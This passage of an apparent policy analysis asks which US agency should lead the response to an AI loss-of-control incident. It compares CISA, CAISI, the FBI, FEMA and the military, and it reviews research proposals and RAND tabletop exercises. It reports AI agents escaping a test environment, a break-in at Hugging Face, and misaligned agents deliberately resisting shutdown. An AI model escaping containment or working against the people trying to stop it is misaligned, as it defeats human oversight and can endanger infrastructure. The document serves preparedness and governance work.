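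Somani and colleagues wanted governments to agree on criteria for detecting a loss of control, track computing resources and consider mandatory reporting. They wanted developers to prepare containment measures that are "rapid and flexible". Their advice is useful in almost any country, but they don't say which American department should act on it.

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, gives a much more exact list of duties, borrowed from the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research:

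1. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose unacceptable risks such as a large cyberattack or a loss of control.
2. Any event that weakens a claim in this argument counts as an incident. The developer must notify a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency coordinates emergency containment if necessary.
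3. The agency investigates the cause, with access to the model and its documentation, and can require all relevant developers to fix the weaknesses it finds.

Ortega's trigger is broader than the one in state law because it requires neither harm nor deception. If OpenAI had claimed that its agents could not leave their test environment, it would have had an incident when they first reached the open internet on May 26, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the proposal covers only models that are already public, although Ortega notes that developers could write similar cases for internal use. The developer also writes the claims, and a cautious lawyer would make them few and vague, so the agency would need to review each case before release. Ortega does not say which agency this should be.

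*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends making NIST's AI centre the government's "interagency lead for AI risks" and giving it enough money to do the job. A new working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council would coordinate policy. CNAS suggests modelling it on the Cyber Response Group, which meets regularly and can resolve disagreements before an emergency. The working group would also keep playbooks listing the government's legal powers, so that officials would know before an incident what laws such as the Defense Production Act allow.

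However, CNAS gives the centre this role mainly to keep the government informed about AI. For incident response, CNAS recommends connecting the agencies better, updating CISA's playbooks with help from AI companies, holding regular exercises and reviewing each incident afterwards. Under this proposal, officials would know whom to ask about a model but could still disagree about who was leading the response.

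In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes different responses to accidental and adversarial loss of control. Accidental loss of control results from how systems are connected, for example when many AI agents interact too fast for people to intervene. Breaking the connection ends the problem, so Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers like the trading halts on a stock exchange. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately works against the people trying to stop it. The government would then escalate from isolating particular machines to closing networks and, in the worst cases, cutting off power.

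Under these definitions, a misaligned agent can be an adversary even if no person attacked anyone, which is a good reason not to assign every incident without a human attacker to a safety regulator. Gruetzemacher thinks that circuit-breakers could be set up now with little political difficulty, but that escalation would need authorisation at the national security level. Cutting power to a region could kill people, so only the president should be able to approve it.

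The Future Society focuses on testing how well existing laws would work in a national security crisis, together with federal officials, congressional staff and state agencies. It also supports tools for tracking advanced chips and identifying AI agents cryptographically, which would help whichever agency was in charge find the copies in Case D.

### What the bills would choose

The bills are more specific about who would be responsible, but most deal with regulating or stopping models, not coordinating a response. The table lists them alongside the research proposals.

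| Proposal | What it would create | Who would be responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues (2024) | Emergency preparedness unit, hotline and inspectors | Not settled |
| Somani and colleagues (2025) | Shared criteria for detection, with plans for escalation and containment | Governments and developers together |
| Ortega (2025) | 24-hour notice, emergency containment and compulsory fixes | An unnamed government agency |
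| CNAS (2025) | A technical centre and a White House working group | NIST's AI centre for AI risks, the White House for policy |
| Gruetzemacher (2026) | Circuit-breakers and graduated escalation | Depends on the kind of incident |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill (2025) | Compulsory testing programme | Energy Department |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Power to suspend work on a model | Commerce Department |
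| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Power to order emergency action | Department of Homeland Security |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Pause on advanced AI development | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |

The Commerce, Homeland Security and Energy departments could each contribute to a response. Commerce oversees CAISI, Homeland Security oversees CISA, and Energy's laboratories have long experience with nuclear weapons. Stix and colleagues point out that the Hawley and Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department evaluate how likely a loss of control is. This is useful preparation but a different job from managing an incident.

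Another approach is to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report that recommends this. The designation would give AI companies access to more federal services and tools, and would probably give CISA closer contacts inside them. But it is mainly meant to protect models and data centres from cyberthreats, whereas a loss-of-control incident might require CISA to protect others from a model.

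Congress is still arguing about more basic questions than who should lead. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to set safety standards and test more rigorously whether models can escape closed environments (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). By December, House Democrats were planning investigations and new rules, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). This disagreement favours the existing agencies, because a president can put one of them in charge by order, while a new agency needs an act of Congress.

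### What the exercises found

CISA ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents on June 13, 2024. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented emergency. *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024), from WaterISAC, a security network for water utilities, reports that more than 50 AI experts from agencies and companies spent four hours working through a cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system and practising sharing information. CISA later used the results in its playbook on voluntary information sharing. WaterISAC lists the exercise's aims but no failures. Because the scenario was a cyber incident from the start, participants probably didn't have to decide whether CISA should lead.

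RAND tested that uncertainty in four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). In each two-hour run, 10 to 16 people, chosen for their careers and knowledge, played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis.

In the first turn of the game, a massive cyberattack hit the United States, and nobody could tell who was responsible. About a week later in game time, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it. The agents were spreading through networks around the world, and their motives were unknown.

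Participants struggled most with attribution. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Threatening Beijing makes little sense if the attacker is an American company's runaway model, and it could start a second crisis. Participants also wanted to analyse AI models quickly, but noted that most people who could do so work for private companies. They had no detailed plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems. Many thought an effective response might be almost impossible by the second turn.

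Four short games can't show how often real officials would make these mistakes. White House leadership was also built into the design, since the players were already sitting in a White House committee. But the finding about attribution is convincing because OpenAI also took about a week to discover its role in the July 2026 break-in.

In a later RAND series, the *Infinite Potential* report on the Viral Uplift scenario (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, in which someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and causes a pandemic. The government already has a biological annex for that case and knows which department leads, but the players in Robot Insurgency had no equivalent. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of such simulations, so it would not be difficult to test different lead agencies in the same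 scenario.

NIST's workshop in May 2026 consisted of talks and panels, so participants did not act out an incident. But the speakers described in detail where ordinary incident response fails with AI. According to NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity identified four weak points:

- Signs of trouble may appear in a model's reasoning and not in network traffic.
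- Responders have to contain an agent by limiting what it is authorised to do, because isolating part of a network may not be enough.
- Recovery has to produce evidence that the system is under proper control again, as well as repaired software.
- Investigators may be unable to reconstruct what happened unless someone recorded the conditions beforehand.

Robert Saul, who leads a response team at Amazon Web Services, added that the engineers who know a model best may never have responded to an incident. All of this makes the developer's cooperation more important, since an outside agency cannot easily limit an AI agent's permissions or recreate missing records. Violet Turri, of the Pittsburgh institute that first housed CERT, recommended a federal incident database with mandatory disclosure. The closing panel, held two months before the break-in, discussed roles and responsibilities for AI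 agents and included Ian Reynolds of Hugging Face.

The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit supported by AI companies, also spoke. Its slides, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), warn against "assuming reporting mandates substitute for response capability". They also advise against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. The forum's members would have to meet those deadlines, so they have an interest in longer ones. The brief initial notice that Arnold and Llerena suggest would address most of the objection to short deadlines.

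Much of the AI companies' own planning is about politics. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, Axios, 2026) reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are preparing for the public's reaction to a catastrophic AI event. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, or even power and water. Many people in the industry expect a major event within six to 12 months.

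The planners test worst-case scenarios but focus mainly on educating members of Congress. They assume that Democrats would move quickly to shut down AI, and that economic damage and freely available models would make a shutdown difficult. OpenAI told Axios that it runs exercises on a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi does not mention any federal agency taking part. This is a missed opportunity, because the companies and the government would need each other's help within hours of an incident.

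### How the candidates compare

The table gives rough judgements based on the powers and staff each candidate has now or, for a new agency, those Congress could provide.

| | Legal power over a developer | Technical skill | Speed | Access to the developer | Independence | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CISA** | Very little | Strong on networks, weaker on models | Fast | By invitation | Fair | Good, through other cyber response teams |
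| **CAISSI** | None | Strong on models | Slow, with no emergency service | Good, but voluntary | Mixed, since it also promotes innovation | Some, through foreign AI institutes |
| **FBI** | Can obtain evidence if it suspects a crime | Strong on intrusions, weaker on models | Fast in a criminal case | By warrant if necessary | Fair | Good, through foreign police |
| **FEMA** | None | Very little on AI | Fast with relief | None | Fair | Little |
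| **NSA or the military** | Little at home | Strong | Fast | Voluntary, or through contracts | Weak, because the military buys models | Strongest |
| **White House coordinator** | Little directly, but can direct agencies | Borrowed from agencies | Fast | Good with chief executives | Weakest | Good, through diplomacy |
| **New agency** | As much as Congress grants | Would have to recruit | Slow to set up | By right, if the law provides it | Potentially strongest | Would have to build contacts |

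CISA is the best choice to lead in the first hours. Victims already know how to contact it, and it can help them before anyone has identified the attacker. Experts are concerned that the White House's AI task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*). But CISA is short of staff and depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

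CAISSI would be better at judging whether a model is still dangerous. Engineers may also speak more freely to scientists who can't prosecute them, but that relationship is fragile. CNAS mentions a frontier developer whose lawyers reportedly advised it not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological and similar dangers, because doing so risked liability or regulation. Lawyers would probably worry even more after an incident. CAISSI would also need people on call at night.

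If the developer refuses to cooperate, the FBI has an advantage over both, because it can ask a judge to order the developer to hand over the logs. It also has field offices across the country and officers in many American embassies. It could reasonably lead in Case A while the attacker is unknown. But fear of prosecution could keep engineers from explaining how to stop the model, and in Cases B and C there may be no crime to investigate.

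FEMA knows more than the other candidates about running an operation that involves dozens of agencies and all the states. It should coordinate relief if an AI agent cuts off water or electricity. But it can't judge whether the agent will do so again, so its experienced managers would be more useful on loan to another agency that deals with the AI system itself.

The NSA and the military would be most useful against copies of a model running overseas. US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, can operate against foreign computers. But most frontier developers are American companies, and the United States has good reasons to limit what soldiers and foreign-intelligence agencies do at home. The Pentagon also has a conflict of interest. A department negotiating a contract with a developer, as the Pentagon was with Anthropic in February, shouldn't also decide whether that developer's model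 is an emergency.

A White House coordinator could quickly settle disputes between departments. President Trump created something close to this role on October 4, when he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. An intelligence chief suits one part of the job because he can combine secret reports from different agencies. CNAS notes that before the September 11 attacks the government had the necessary intelligence but kept it in separate places.

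But none of those four officials runs an agency that responds to incidents. Geller quotes Trump as saying the group will "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with companies, infrastructure operators and civil society. That could include emergencies, but the wording doesn't make this clear. The coordinator would also have to borrow investigators and engineers from the agencies, some of which aren't represented in the group.

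A new agency could have what the existing agencies lack, including inspectors, engineers and the power to stop a model. CNAS gives aviation as a precedent. Before the Federal Aviation Administration opened in 1958, several agencies and the military shared responsibility for air safety, which led to conflicts and weak enforcement. CNAS cautions that AI is a less specialised technology than aircraft, with more varied risks. The larger problem is how long a new agency would take to get ready. A single federal regulation typically takes two or three years to write, and the agency would have to compete with AI companies for engineers. Congress might still create one, but another body would have to lead in the meantime.

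### The danger of abuse

An official with the power to stop dangerous models could also use it to punish a developer by stopping a profitable one. The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic has already raised this concern. Even a short suspension could do a developer lasting harm, because companies release major models every few months, and customers would switch to a competitor and might not return.

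Companies could also abuse the power. A developer could report a rival's minor incident as an emergency, or lend the government experts who already believed the rival was reckless. Curi reports that executives want to shape the laws Washington will turn to after a catastrophe. They have useful knowledge, but a law passed in a panic and drafted with help from the largest companies could easily serve those companies better than the public or smaller competitors.

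These dangers are greatest with a White House coordinator and smallest with an independent agency whose head the president cannot easily dismiss, although the Supreme Court has become less willing to protect such officials. The government should still have a stop power, because a president without one would probably stretch an older statute. A specific law could require technical staff to publish their finding before a political official signs an order, or soon afterwards if publication would help attackers. It could also make orders expire quickly and let courts examine the facts early. CNAS recommends regular reports to Congress on AI and national security, quarterly at first and partly secret if necessary. If these reports included every stop order, Congress could more easily notice a pattern of targeting one company.

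### Splitting the lead

Since no candidate does well on every test, the government could divide the lead, for example by cause. The FBI would handle attacks and CAISI would handle misaligned models. This division fails while the cause is unknown, as it was at first in July and in RAND's exercises.

Dividing the lead by stage would work better, because each change would depend on something officials can observe:

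1. While the source is unknown, CISA coordinates and helps the victims. The FBI collects evidence, and CAISSI calls the leading developers to ask whether any of their agents are missing.
2. When a developer recognises its model, CAISSI takes over the work with the developer. CISA stays with the victims.
3. If essential services fail, FEMA coordinates relief. The White House decides on any drastic step, such as closing a network.
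4. Once the system has stopped, investigators who did not manage the response find out why it happened.

Case C would start at the second stage, because the developer would discover the problem. Case D might involve the first three stages at once, with NSA and the military helping to find copies abroad. The last stage would have separate investigators, as in aviation, where the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but does not write the safety rules. This lets it criticise the regulator as well as the airline.

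Each handover is a risk, as the change of lead agency during the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The outgoing lead should therefore stay in charge until the new one confirms that it has taken over, and the same small team should support both. Fewer handovers would also help, so CISA might keep the lead throughout a minor incident.

Without new legislation, CAISSI would still have to ask for the developer's cooperation in the second stage. An exercise could show how serious a problem that is. In RAND's exercise, players faced agents that nobody controlled. A harder version would involve a known developer whose lawyers refuse to switch off the model just as CISA is handing over to CAISSI.
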